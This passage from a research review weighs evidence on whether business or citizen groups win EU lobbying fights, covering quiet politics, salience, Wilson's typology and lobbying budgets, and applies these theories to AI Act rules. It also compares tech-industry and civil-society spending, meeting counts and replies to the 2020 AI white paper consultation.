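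Business again did worse on this measure, but its gap with citizen groups shrank from about 40% of a standard deviation to about 20%. The measure also keeps some of the original asymmetry, because a perfect defence scores 1 and a perfect victory for change can score 2. The evidence that business did worse is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much worse it did.

Bargaining may distort the scores further. In a comment on the blog summary by Dür and colleagues, a reader who had worked in lobbying pointed out that companies ask for more than they expect to get. Suppose the reversion point is 0, the outcome is 50, and a company would be happy with 40. If it says so, it scores +30, but if it demands 0, it scores −50. Exaggeration does not lower a citizen group's score, since a group that wants 60 scores +50 whether it demands 60 or 100. Checking the officials' answers against consultation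 papers cannot correct for this, because a group would probably make the same demand in both places.

### Whether success means influence

Success can also differ from influence. If a law would have landed at 90 without lobbying, and manufacturers who wanted 0 talked lawmakers down to 40, the manufacturers score −40 even though they changed the law by 50 points. The EU's data protection regulation may be an example. Google, Facebook and Microsoft opposed it, and lawmakers received more than 3,000 proposed amendments in Parliament alone. In early 2015, Dür and colleagues expected the law to pass in a weaker form than the Commission had proposed but still be a defeat for business. It passed in 2016, and their measure counts it as a loss for the companies, however much the companies weakened it.

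Dür and colleagues reply that any one group may be lucky, but luck alone would not produce a consistent link between the type of group and its success. Luck could produce such a link, however, if citizen groups regularly want what the Commission was going to do anyway, because they would then regularly succeed without influencing the outcome.

The statistical model partly answers this, because it compares groups at the same distance from the Commission. Each extra point of distance was associated with 0.84 points less success. However, the model does not account for which side of the Commission a group is on. With the median figures, a company at 40 and a citizen group at 100 are both 30 points from the Commission's position of 70, yet the company scores 30 and the citizen group 50. Part of the remaining gap could therefore come from the direction each wanted to move policy, rather than from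 anything the groups did.

The study is stronger evidence that business often fails to preserve the status quo than that citizen groups are powerful. Its results also fit the theory that the Commission's allies usually win, because those allies were usually citizen groups from 2008 to 2010.

### What the sample leaves out

To exclude purely procedural proposals, the researchers required all but six of those they sampled to have been mentioned by at least two of five major newspapers. They also asked only about issues on which groups disagreed, and only about groups that had played a prominent part. These choices favour disputed topics. The researchers found that business does best where conflict is low, so a sample with more obscure laws would probably show business losing less often.

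The study also misses whatever companies won before the Commission published its proposal. *Firm Lobbying in the European Union*, a working paper, gives an example from car testing. Volkswagen told the Commission in an email that topics such as cold-start and high-speed tests "must be deleted". The final proposal did not include the high-speed test, though Volkswagen may not have caused the change.

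Dür and colleagues answer that business strongly opposed many of the proposals in their sample, which is hard to explain if business controls the agenda. This is a good argument against complete control, but the proposals could still have been stricter without early lobbying.

In a later conference paper, *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*, Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen examined EU policy on chemicals, finance and trade negotiations. They studied whole policy areas so that they could see which ideas never became proposals. They rejected the claims that business wins by controlling the agenda and that it makes up for losses on one law with gains on a related one. But they accepted that business does better on decisions made outside the legislative process, which they tested using trade negotiations. If that holds more widely, companies should do better in the guidelines, codes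 and standards that follow an AI law than in the law itself.

### Studies that found no difference between types of group

Other researchers have found that business and citizen groups do about equally well. Christine Mahoney reached this conclusion in *Brussels Versus the Beltway* (2008), a comparison of lobbying in the EU and Washington. Klüver found the same in *Die Macht der Informationen* (2012) for 2,696 interest groups that responded to consultations on 56 Commission proposals.

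Klüver used a computer program that estimates a text's position from how often it uses particular words. With it, she placed each group's submission on the same scale as the Commission's preliminary draft, its formal proposal and the final law. She counted a group as successful if policy moved closer to the group's position than the preliminary draft had been. To check the method, she asked groups to name their partners and opponents, and the program had put 80% of those who answered on the correct side.

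She compared companies with sectional groups, which represent one part of society, such as farmers or chemical manufacturers, and with cause groups, which are open to anyone who shares their aim. Neither type was clearly more or less likely to succeed than companies, either before or after the formal proposal.

Much of the disagreement with Dür and colleagues may come from where each study starts measuring. Suppose there is no existing rule (0 on the scale), the Commission's draft is at 80 and the final law is at 50. Klüver measures from the draft, so a company that wanted 0 has succeeded, because the law moved 30 points towards it, and an environmental group that wanted 100 has failed. Dür and colleagues measure from the existing policy, so the company has lost 50 points and the environmental group has gained 50. Business could therefore lose from most new laws and still be as good as anyone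 else at changing drafts. Klüver's measure is closer to what lobbyists can affect once a draft exists, while the other is closer to how much the law helps or harms them.

Klüver also explained success differently, by how much information a group's whole side supplied compared with its opponents. When a side's share of the information rose from 25% to 50%, its members' chance of success rose by about 13 percentage points in lobbying before the formal proposal and 10 points in lobbying afterwards. The amount a single group supplied made no clear difference. She measured information by counting words, so a long submission counted for more than a short one, however useful each was.

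In separate research, Klüver found that richer groups supply more information, so wealth may help a whole side even if it doesn't help an individual group. She also notes that the Commission helps fund the creation of European-level associations. Where this money goes to citizen groups, it resembles the government support that Galbraith thought countervailing power often needed.

Klüver later expanded this work in her book *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), which adds public support and economic power to information as things a coalition can offer. In a review, Voltolini objected that the method cannot show how lobbying produced its effects and covers only groups that answer consultations. The data would omit a company that telephoned a minister instead.

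Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen now make a weaker claim. They conclude in *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union* (2019) that business is "no more influential than other interests", which is much closer to Klüver and Mahoney. All these studies are hard to reconcile with the idea that business usually gets its way in EU legislation, but they give less reason to think that citizen groups usually win.

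### Who sets the agenda

According to the Amsterdam Centre for European Studies (ACES 2021), the political scientist Marcel Hanegraaff was surprised by findings that corporate lobbying had lost influence, so he studied how issues get onto the EU's agenda. He found that multinational companies were influential at that stage.

Stevens, in *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* (2025), found that citizen groups had more influence on the agenda than business did, but only when they attracted media attention. He studied 56 issues, using interviews with 37 Commission officials and 148 interest-group representatives, and 818 media articles. He measured influence both by comparing what groups wanted with what reached the agenda and by asking them how influential they thought they had been.

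Stevens attributes this to the Commission's changing needs at each stage. When officials choose priorities, they want to know what the public will support, which citizen groups can tell them. Companies mainly offer technical expertise, which becomes useful when officials write the details. *Lobbying Across Policy Stages* (Stevens 2024) makes a related argument about tactics, that groups applying political pressure have the advantage in setting the agenda. Stevens's explanation fits Bouwen's account, in which groups gain access by providing expertise, but limits it to the drafting stage.

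This evidence may be unreliable because groups can misjudge their own influence or have reasons to misstate it. A citizen group wants to impress its donors, and a company may prefer to seem harmless. The issues studied also came from the European Green Deal, the EU's programme of climate and environmental policy, where citizen groups were unusually well established and the Commission had already promised to act. Citizen groups might do worse on a newer subject with fewer organised supporters.

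Dür and colleagues also argued that citizen groups benefit from their easier access to Parliament. *More business as usual?*, a study of 70 EU issues, found little difference between Parliament and the Commission in the mix of interests that lobby them. If Parliament does help citizen groups, it is probably because MEPs respond to them differently than the Commission does, not because fewer companies lobby there.

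### What the view predicts for AI rules

The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, was new regulation under the ordinary legislative procedure, on a subject where groups disagreed. This view predicts that companies would end up with stricter rules than without the Act, even if they won many concessions. It also predicts that they would do best on clauses that no citizen group contested.

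The theory's prediction for AI safety rules depends on what offsets business influence. If it is the Commission's own wish to regulate, the rules should survive even though few groups lobby for them. If it is lobbying by citizen groups, the rules should be weaker than those on subjects such as privacy, where citizen groups are better organised.

The prediction reverses when the Commission wants to loosen an existing law. Companies become the Commission's allies, and because the existing law is now the reversion point, citizen groups that want to keep it unchanged cannot score above zero. Stevens warns that business may regain its advantage in setting the agenda now that the EU prioritizes deregulation and simplification. The AI omnibus is therefore a useful test of whether citizen groups had strength of their own or mainly benefited from a Commission that wanted to regulate.

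## The view that public attention and the place of decision settle who wins

Other political scientists expect the winning interest group to vary with an issue's salience, meaning how much media and public attention it gets, and with the body that decides. A company could then lose a public fight over a law and win a year later in the committee that writes the details.

### Quiet politics

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer tries to acquire a company against its managers' wishes. These rules help decide who controls a country's largest companies, but few voters think about them. Culpepper found that organised managers largely made the rules themselves. In his final chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, he drew the general lesson that "business power goes down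 as political salience goes up".

Culpepper's explanation starts with politicians' incentives. A minister who spent months mastering takeover law would win few votes for it and might annoy several large employers. It is easier to defer to the managers, who know the subject and have staff to explain it. Culpepper thinks managers gain more influence from this deference and their greater capacity to lobby than from campaign donations. He calls the result quiet politics, meaning decisions on technical matters that few people outside the affected industry follow. Politics can be quiet in this sense even when all the documents are public, provided few people read them.

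Once voters care about an issue, politicians take a risk by ignoring them, and managers have to find allies and persuade the public like everyone else. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, describe how this happened with executive pay in Switzerland. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, people learned how much its managers had earned. Campaigners launched a popular initiative against "fat-cat salaries" in 2006, business opposed it, and 67.9% of voters approved it in March 2013.

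Quiet politics can benefit unions as well as business. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper cites research on Denmark, where strong trade unions also prefer to make deals with employers out of public view. Quiet politics favours groups that are already included in negotiations. In most countries, business is included most often, followed by unions and then citizen groups.

### The place of decision

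Schattschneider argued in 1960 that the outcome of a conflict depends on who gets drawn into it, so the side losing in private has a reason to involve the public. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones added in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that groups look for the institution most likely to favour them. A campaigner who fails to persuade an agency may try a court or a parliamentary committee.

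*Affluence, congruence, and lobbying success in EU climate policy* (De Bruycker and Colli, 2023) draws on earlier research in which MEPs responded more to political pressure, while officials mainly needed technical expertise, as Bouwen had argued. Expert committees are a more extreme case. Culpepper argues that they have a built-in bias towards business, because companies appoint many of the experts and some are managers themselves. On quiet issues, nobody challenges this bias unless companies disagree with one another. Dür and colleagues' finding that business did better where Parliament was only consulted fits the same pattern.

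Public attention usually depends on where a decision is made, since journalists cover parliaments more than standards committees. But a newspaper may expose what a standards committee is doing, and a parliament may pass an amendment that no journalist has noticed. A famous law can also contain hundreds of obscure clauses. Testing this view therefore requires measuring attention clause by clause, because coverage of the whole law is weak evidence of who was watching a particular definition or exemption.

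### Wilson's four types of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson tried to predict the kind of politics a proposal would produce from the people it would help and hurt. According to Contemporary Thinkers' page on *The Politics of Regulation*, the 1980 book that Wilson edited on the subject, he had sent students to study government agencies because he thought capture theory and similar economic accounts were misguided. His scheme asks whether a change in policy concentrates its costs on a few people or spreads them widely, and then asks the same about its benefits. Stanford's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a teaching handout, supplies the examples here:

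| Costs | Benefits | Type of politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group | Telecommunications rules |
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Entrepreneurial | Closing loopholes |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Client | River and harbour works |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian | Higher welfare payments |

A dispute between AI developers and publishers over copyright would be interest-group politics, because both sides have a lot at stake and can afford to lobby. AI safety rules are an example of entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers would bear the cost and nearly everyone would benefit.

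The United States adopted many laws of the entrepreneurial type in the 1960s and 1970s, including strict rules on pollution and car safety, although by Olson's reasoning such laws should rarely pass. Wilson attributed their passage to policy entrepreneurs, who can act for the public without first organising it. A policy entrepreneur may be a politician, an official or a campaigner such as Ralph Nader, who made car safety a national issue. Entrepreneurs need attention, often from a scandal or a disaster, that lasts until the law passes.

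Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, points out that Wilson classified changes in policy. The same duty can therefore produce two kinds of politics, depending on whether it is being imposed or removed. A law that imposes a testing duty on developers concentrates costs and spreads benefits. A later amendment that removes the duty does the reverse, so it belongs to client politics, where the few who gain have a strong reason to lobby and the many who lose may not notice. A safety rule that passed because of a scandal might therefore be repealed once public attention fades.

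*Models of Regulation*, DeLong's (1982) review of Wilson's book, repeats a serious objection from the law professor Peter Schuck that often nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will get the benefits. This is a particular problem for AI safety because people disagree about how likely the severe harms are, and a start-up that builds on another company's model cannot easily tell whether a safety duty on that company would protect the start-up or raise its costs. When the stakes are this unclear, people's beliefs about them matter more, and lobbyists can try to change those beliefs.

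Wilson also noticed that officials can be strict without any lobbying, because they fear being blamed for a catastrophe. DeLong gives the example of American drug regulators, who worried more about approving another thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects, than about patients who died waiting for a medicine. Officials who supervise AI models could similarly fear an accident with a model they had allowed. Wilson did not expect his scheme to explain everything, and thought a single theory of regulatory politics about as useful as a single explanation "of politics generally, or of disease".

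### Evidence that money matters most when few people are watching

Stevens and De Bruycker (2020), in *Influence, affluence and media salience*, tested Culpepper's idea on EU policy. They used 41 issues on which Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey, had polled citizens between 2012 and 2014. They then surveyed lobbyists who had worked on these issues, and 183 replied. A group counted as influential only if it considered itself influential and at least one other respondent on the issue agreed. After controlling for such things as a group's type, its position and the number of groups involved, they estimated the chance that a group would be influential:

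| Media attention | One member of staff | 50 members of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 70% |
| High | 25% | 7% |

Culpepper's theory predicts the result in the first row but not the one in the second. Attention should shrink the advantage of a large staff, but the theory gives no reason why a large staff should become a handicap. It may look like one because large groups assign more people to fights they are already losing. Fifty people is a very large Brussels office, so few real groups probably fit the right-hand column.

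Stevens and De Bruycker's example of a salient issue shows how much findings about influence depend on the definition used. The Commission's 2011 proposal for a tax on financial transactions attracted heavy coverage. The European Network on Debt and Development, with five people in Brussels, counted as influential, while the European Savings and Retail Banking Group, with more than 30, did not. But governments never agreed on the tax, so the banks, which opposed it, got the outcome they wanted and the campaigners did not, despite their reputation for influence.

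### Evidence on public support

Public attention should help a group only if the public agrees with it. Rasmussen, Mäder and Reher (2018), in *With a Little Help from the People?*, examined 50 policy issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They chose issues from opinion surveys, used news coverage to identify what advocates wanted, and checked whether each advocate got the policy it wanted. Groups that spoke for diffuse interests were more likely to succeed when the public agreed with them, but public support made no clear difference for business groups.

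This finding favors citizen groups with popular causes, but it does not mean that business always wins. Public support may make no difference to companies because they succeed without it, or because they mostly lobby on questions where politicians pay little attention to polls. The study covers national policy, and voters can punish a national government for ignoring them more easily than they can punish the Commission.

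In 2024 De Bruycker and a co-author reached a less encouraging result for the EU. They reused the same 41 issues and 183 replies and scored each group by the share of respondents on its issue who called it influential. They measured public support for a group by the share of Europeans who sided with it in the Eurobarometer poll. For instance, the European Banking Federation opposed further rules on pay in the financial sector, and only 12% of Europeans agreed with it.

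Larger groups again had more influence, with a predicted score of 10% for a group with one member of staff in Brussels and 25% for one with 50. Public support made no clear difference on its own. It raised the scores of groups with more than about 20 staff, but not those of smaller groups. Extra staff helped only groups that had at least half the public on their side. De Bruycker and the co-author reason that a group needs money to turn public agreement into pressure, for example by running campaigns and briefing journalists.

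De Bruycker and Colli instead studied lobbying success, using the six climate policy issues in this dataset. They counted a group as successful if it wanted stricter policy and the EU adopted binding rules, or if it opposed stricter policy and the EU adopted none. Both money and public support were associated with success. Groups that spent at least €1 million a year on lobbying had an 87% chance of success, compared with 71% for those that spent €100,000 or less. A group that 40% of citizens agreed with had a 34% chance, and one that 60% agreed with had an 85% chance. A bigger budget made a difference only when public support was between 40% and 72%. Above that range, groups were likely to succeed even if they spent little.

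These figures look more precise than they are. The EU adopted binding rules on five of the six issues, so on those five everyone who wanted stricter policy counted as a winner. Of the 109 groups with a clear position, 88 wanted stricter policy and 87 succeeded. Public support has only one value for each side of an issue, so its effect is estimated from at most 12 values. A company that opposed a directive but got most of it weakened still counted as a loser. De Bruycker and Colli acknowledge this last problem and say they may underestimate the influence of groups that opposed stricter rules.

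### Why the results conflict

Separating success from influence resolves part of the conflict. When De Bruycker and Colli checked their results using a measure of perceived influence, public support no longer helped. They conclude that lawmakers respond to the public directly, and that groups on the popular side benefit without having caused the outcome. This could reconcile Rasmussen and colleagues, who measured success, with the 2024 study, which measured reputation. A small citizen group with a popular cause may often get what it wants, while other lobbyists reasonably don't consider it influential.

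The choice of measure can reverse the apparent effect of money. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, surveyed 312 organisations involved in Swiss energy policy and compared three measures of influence. Organisations with larger political budgets rated their own influence higher, and others named them as influential more often. But a comparison of their consultation replies with the bills that parliament passed showed that they were less likely to get what they had asked for. Larger budgets may bring a reputation for influence more reliably than they bring results, or organisations may spend most where they expect to lose.

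Groups may also misstate their own influence. Requiring a second opinion, as Stevens and De Bruycker did, removes some unfounded claims but adds another bias, because, as Oeri and colleagues warn, other people notice public campaigns more than private meetings. This could produce some of the pattern that Stevens and De Bruycker found, because respondents see the small group that leads the campaign on a salient issue but may be able to name only the large associations on a quiet one. The lobbyists were also recalling disputes that had often begun several years earlier.

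Measurement does not fully explain the difference in results, however. Stevens and De Bruycker's results imply that extra staff would greatly help a rich group with an unpopular position on an issue the press ignores, while the 2024 results imply that extra staff would not help it at all. Yet both analyses rely on the same lobbyists' judgements of influence. The 2024 model controlled for media attention but did not let the effect of extra staff vary with it, so its average result may hide unpopular groups' success on issues with little coverage.

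All four studies also started from questions that pollsters had chosen to ask. Such a sample would never include a clause on how to calculate a technical threshold, although quiet politics should be strongest on clauses of that kind. There is therefore least evidence on the decisions to which Culpepper's theory applies best. The studies give firmer support to the claim that the value of money varies between issues than to any particular estimate of how much it varies.

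### Whether attention is a cause

Salient issues may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Journalists cover conflict and proposals that already have a good chance of passing, so business might lose on salient issues even if the coverage had no effect.

An experiment can rule this out for one step in the argument. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026, *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*) surveyed people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and assigned some respondents to read news coverage of the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. In all four countries, the coverage increased support for regulating technology companies and made the issue more important to readers. Anger accounted for part of the change in their policy views. People who considered the issue more important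 were also more willing to act on it politically.

Coverage can therefore change opinion, but the experiment does not show that lawmakers then change the rules. In *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, a podcast interview with Kempf (2026), Culpepper said that scandals mostly activate views people already hold and that reform also needs a policy entrepreneur with a proposal ready. Prospect's reviewer of *Billionaire Backlash*, his book with Taeku Lee, counts Viviane Reding, the commissioner who proposed the EU's data protection regulation, among these entrepreneurs. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, another interview about the book, Grossmann says that scandals have a mixed record of leading to policy change, especially in the United States.

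### Whether money can buy attention

Companies can also win by seeking public attention. Morgan and Ibsen describe a campaign by German banks against EU rules on how much capital they must hold. The banks could have kept this technical subject quiet, but they persuaded other businesses and trade unions that the rules would reduce lending to small firms, and the EU loosened them. Swiss business associations likewise won a widely publicized referendum on inheritance tax by warning that the tax would drive investment away, only a few years after losing the one on executive pay. Lindblom thought governments would anticipate such a loss of investment without anyone mentioning it, but the Swiss associations made the threat part of their public campaign.

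The tactic does not always work. Before Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership, large companies warned of the economic cost of leaving, and their opponents dismissed the warnings as "Project Fear". Public attention makes the result less certain for business but does not guarantee defeat.

Morgan and Ibsen conclude that no issue is quiet or noisy by nature, although technical standards are unlikely to become very salient. Culpepper partly disagrees, arguing that voters in most countries reliably care about some subjects, such as income tax and immigration. If he is right, there are limits to what a publicity budget can achieve. The 2024 study offers some support, since it found no relation between the size of a group's staff and the popularity of its position. Spending had apparently not won wealthy groups public agreement, though it might still have kept issues quiet or gained coverage.

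Companies have a further advantage if their owners control the media. Culpepper told Kempf that this worried him and named Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and the French businessman Vincent Bolloré. His theory depends on journalists having a reason to expose business even when a business employs them.

### What the three views predict for AI rules

The predictions differ most clearly across four cases:

| Case | Business dominates | Citizen groups often win | Attention and place decide |
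|---|---|---|---|
| Public fight over a new law | Companies remove or gut the duties they oppose most | The law is stricter than the status quo, though companies win concessions | Companies lose on the questions in the news and win on obscure clauses |
| Technical rules written afterwards | Companies get most of what they want because officials need their expertise | Companies regain some ground, but less where the Commission controls the text | Companies do much better than in the law, unless the drafting becomes news |
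| Revision that loosens the law | Companies get most of the cuts they ask for | Companies gain because the Commission is now their ally, and citizen groups can only limit the losses | Cuts that look technical pass, while cuts to well-known protections fail |
| Issue with no organised advocate | Rules are weak or absent | Rules survive if the Commission wants them, but companies win more concessions | Rules are weak until an incident or a policy entrepreneur brings attention, and may weaken again when it fades |

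AI safety rules could fall under any of these headings. If they have few organised advocates, the last row applies to them, even during a public fight over the rest of the law.

All three views predict that companies will do well in technical rules, so a business victory there would do little to distinguish between them. Comparing clauses that journalists covered with similar clauses they ignored would be more informative. The revision would also be weak evidence if companies got everything they wanted. A mixed result would be more useful, because it would show whether the surviving protections were those with active citizen groups behind them, those with public attention or those that companies had never much minded.

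The view that business dominates would be weakened if companies were broadly united against a costly duty, lobbied hard against it, and still faced something close to what its supporters wanted. The duty would also have to survive the technical rules and the revision, since this view allows companies to recover later what they lose in public. A strict duty that hurts small rivals more than large companies would support the view only if the large companies had asked for it beforehand.

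Citizen groups often win, perhaps because the Commission wants to regulate or because their own lobbying works. The first explanation would fail if companies defeated strict duties that the Commission had proposed and still supported. The second would fail if duties backed by citizen groups fared no better than equally costly duties without that backing. The best evidence that the groups have strength of their own would be a revision in which they saved protections that the Commission wanted to cut.

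The attention view would fail if companies did as well on widely reported clauses as on those the press ignored. It would also be less credible if coverage of a clause rose sharply during negotiations and the text did not move towards what the public wanted. Researchers would need to measure attention before they looked at the result. Otherwise they could explain any outcome by calling an issue salient whenever business lost and quiet whenever it won.

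## What companies and civil society want from AI rules, and what they spend

Companies have far more resources for lobbying over AI than civil society does, as the view that business dominates lawmaking assumes, although nobody knows exactly how large the gap is. The two sides want some of the same things, although much writing about lobbying assumes that their aims are opposed. In 2020, both told the Commission that they wanted binding rules.

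### What companies spend

LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a joint report with the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, adds up the budgets of the 173 companies and business associations that declare at least €1 million a year for lobbying the EU. In May 2026 the total was €381.75 million:

| Sector | Declared lobbying budgets (€ million a year) |
|---|---|
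| Technology | 73 |
| Finance | 66.75 |
| Energy | 52 |
| Chemicals and agribusiness | 46.5 |
| General business associations | 32.5 |
| All others | 111 |

The technology figure comes from just 23 organisations. Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft declare at least €34 million of it between them, which fits Olson's expectation that the largest members of an industry pay most of its lobbying costs. The sector's budget has grown by 58% since 2020, although the number of organisations has not. Amazon's budget rose from €1.75 million to €9 million and Apple's from €2 million to €8 million.

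The same two groups estimate lobbying spending by the digital industry as a whole at €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that, by the two groups' count, the equivalent of 890 people now work full time on lobbying the EU about technology, up from 699 in 2023.

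### What consumer and digital-rights groups spend

Since a rule change in September 2021, non-commercial organisations have declared only their total budgets, so the best comparison uses the lobbying spending they declared before then.

The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which represents national consumer groups, declared €2.5–2.75 million in lobbying spending for 2019 and the equivalent of about 25 full-time lobbyists, according to LobbyFacts' *Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs (BEUC)*. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of groups that work on privacy and surveillance, declared €300,000–400,000 for 2020 and between five and six lobbyists, according to LobbyFacts' *European Digital Rights (EDRi)*. Together they spent about €3 million a year, while the digital industry spent more than 30 times as much in 2021.

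That ratio is only a rough guide. It overstates the gap because it leaves out trade unions, EDRi's member organisations, groups that work on AI safety and many others. But it also counts BEUC's spending on lobbying about food, energy and banking, which understates the gap. LobbyFacts, a database run by the two campaign groups, marks both declarations as possibly too high.

BEUC's *Financial Information* puts its total income for 2024 at €6.8 million, which is less than the €7 million Microsoft declares spending on lobbying.

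About 40% of BEUC's income came from the EU, mostly as an operating grant. Another 30% came from foundations and 28% from its members, and it takes no money from companies. The EU funding supports Galbraith's argument that the weaker side often needs government help to organise. It also makes BEUC depend on the Commission, which could cut the grant and whose proposals BEUC may want to criticise. Full members pay BEUC 0.45% of their income. Some of them earn part of that income by selling product tests, which fits Olson's by-product theory.

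### How reliable the spending figures are

Companies declare their own lobbying spending, and some of the figures are badly wrong. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory started with 189 organisations that declared at least €1 million, then removed 16 whose figures they found implausible. None of the 16 had a Brussels office or a pass to the European Parliament.

The two groups believe the true total is higher than €381.75 million, because they used the bottom of each spending bracket and left out everyone who declared less than €1 million. They also suspect that many companies declare too little. The food company Danone, for instance, reports a Brussels office and the equivalent of at least two and a half full-time lobbyists on a budget of less than €100,000.

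However, most of the errors found so far were overstatements. After the groups complained about their 2025 list, the register's staff had organisations correct or remove declarations worth €47.7 million. Only €2.5 million of this was spending that companies had failed to declare. The rest was overstated spending or entries that the staff deleted.

The growth figures probably overstate the increase too. The groups took the companies that now declare at least €1 million and looked up what they declared in 2020. The comparison therefore includes companies that have since raised their budgets above that level but leaves out those that have cut theirs below it. Inflation also accounts for some of the increase.

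Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and they made several judgements in compiling the list, such as which sector a company belongs to. They publish their data, so others can check these choices. *Ausgaben für Lobbyarbeit in der EU stark gestiegen* (Eydlin, 2026), an article in the German newspaper Die Zeit, reported the total from the same analysis and is not a separate count.

A bigger problem for testing theories about AI lobbying is that companies do not declare what they spend on each law, so nobody outside them knows how much they spent on the AI Act. Amazon's €9 million, for example, also pays for lobbying on online shopping, cloud computing and delivery.

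### Who gets meetings

*Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) reports that the Financial Times compared the transparency register with the meetings that MEPs and the Commission had published since the June 2024 election. The newspaper found 302 meetings for Google and its subsidiaries, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon, each more than any European company had. Companies and business associations accounted for more than 63% of all meetings with registered organisations.

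But two environmental groups, WWF (431) and Transport & Environment (410), had more meetings than any of these companies. They have still struggled to stop the EU from loosening its climate policy. Transport & Environment said it had become harder to meet members of the centre-right European People's Party, which is the largest group in Parliament and has led the push for deregulation.

Each meeting counts once, whether it is a commissioner's hour with a chief executive or an assistant's short call. The counts also cover meetings on every subject. Only 22 of Google's meetings, about 7% of its total, were about the digital omnibus, the 2025 package of changes to EU technology law. The Financial Times calls its figures estimates because it found errors and gaps in the meeting records. MEPs also logged about 29,000 meetings with organisations that are not on the register.

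Business has a clearer lead at the Commission. Kergueno found that 84 of the 100 organisations with the most Commission meetings represented corporate interests. NGOs' share of meetings with commissioners' personal staff has fallen from 22% under the previous Commission to 16% under the current one, according to a count by the news service Table.Media, cited by LobbyControl.

American companies also get more meetings with the Commission than European ones. They had an average of 5.5 each between 2025 and September 2026, compared with 2.4 for EU companies, according to an analysis by the Dutch trade publication Emerce that Kitson (2026) reports in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*. Excluding American groups that register a European address, such as Google, lowers the ratio from more than two to 1.6. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop general-purpose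 AI models, were among the seven American companies with the most meetings, even though both are much newer to Brussels than Apple or Microsoft.

Each national government decides whom to consult when it puts the AI Act into practice. EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes how its Croatian member Politiscope tried to join the government's working groups on the Act. The country's ombudsperson, its data protection authority and even industry representatives supported including civil society, but the government refused repeated requests. A larger budget would not necessarily have secured the government's permission.

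### What both sides asked for in 2020

The best evidence on what companies and civil society want predates the AI Act. In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper on how it might regulate AI and asked for comments until June. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analysed the replies. Of 1,216 submissions, it excluded 460 that did not identify the sender, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. Of the remaining 505, 201 came from companies and business associations.

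The Commission's questionnaire asked respondents to rate statements from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Tallberg and colleagues averaged the answers to form two scales:

- *Concern about AI* combines six worries: that AI may endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make it harder for victims to get compensation, or be inaccurate.
- *Regulatory stringency* combines six possible legal requirements, covering the quality of training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy and robustness, human oversight, and clear rules on liability and safety.

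A statistical model gave these average scores for each type of organisation:

| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Regulatory stringency |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs, including consumer groups | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business was less worried than every other type of organisation and less keen on strict rules. But its average was still above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the typical company considered mandatory requirements important. The average for NGOs was about half a point higher. The results hardly changed when the researchers looked at each question separately, added organisations from outside the EU or left out those based in Belgium, where many lobby groups have their offices.

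The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, which the researchers measured by factors such as the number of AI companies and start-up funding. The predicted score for business fell from 4.1 in the weakest sector to 3.8 in the strongest on concern, and from 4.4 to 4.1 on stringency. Tallberg and colleagues had expected this because companies in leading countries would gain most from a single European market for AI, while other groups there would have seen more of AI's harms. Another possible reason is that companies in those countries are more likely to develop AI, and so to bear the cost of rules on developers.

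If the scores measured how much regulation each side wanted, the AI Act should have been easy to agree on. On the 0–100 scale that Dür and colleagues used, with 0 meaning no requirements, business would be at about 80 and NGOs at 93. Moving from no requirements to a law at 50 would then have brought policy 50 points closer to what each side wanted. In the EU laws they studied, the median business position was only 27.

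But the questionnaire measured how important respondents thought a requirement was, not how strict they wanted it to be. A company and a privacy group can both call human oversight "very important" even if the company means an employee who can switch the system off and the privacy group means a person who reviews every decision. NGOs' ratings were also so close to the top of the scale that they could not distinguish NGOs that wanted more paperwork from those that wanted a ban. And since the replies were meant for publication, companies had a reason to sound responsible.

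Companies and civil society groups agreed that there should be binding rules, but in their written comments they differed more sharply over who should check compliance and who should pay when something goes wrong. PICUM, an NGO that defends undocumented migrants, wanted a trusted outside body to check compliance, "and not on the basis of self-regulation". A trade union wanted to ban machine-learning software from making decisions about workers if nobody could explain those decisions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, opposed strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was not careless. CCIA warned of a "chilling effect on innovation".

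Respondents also chose to take part, so Tallberg and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to organisations that did not reply.

### What has changed since 2020

The consultation ended more than two years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The closest question to AI safety was only whether AI might endanger safety in general, with no mention of biological weapons or loss of human control. The requirements did not include testing the most capable models or reporting serious incidents. The results therefore provide little evidence of what either side wants from AI safety rules.

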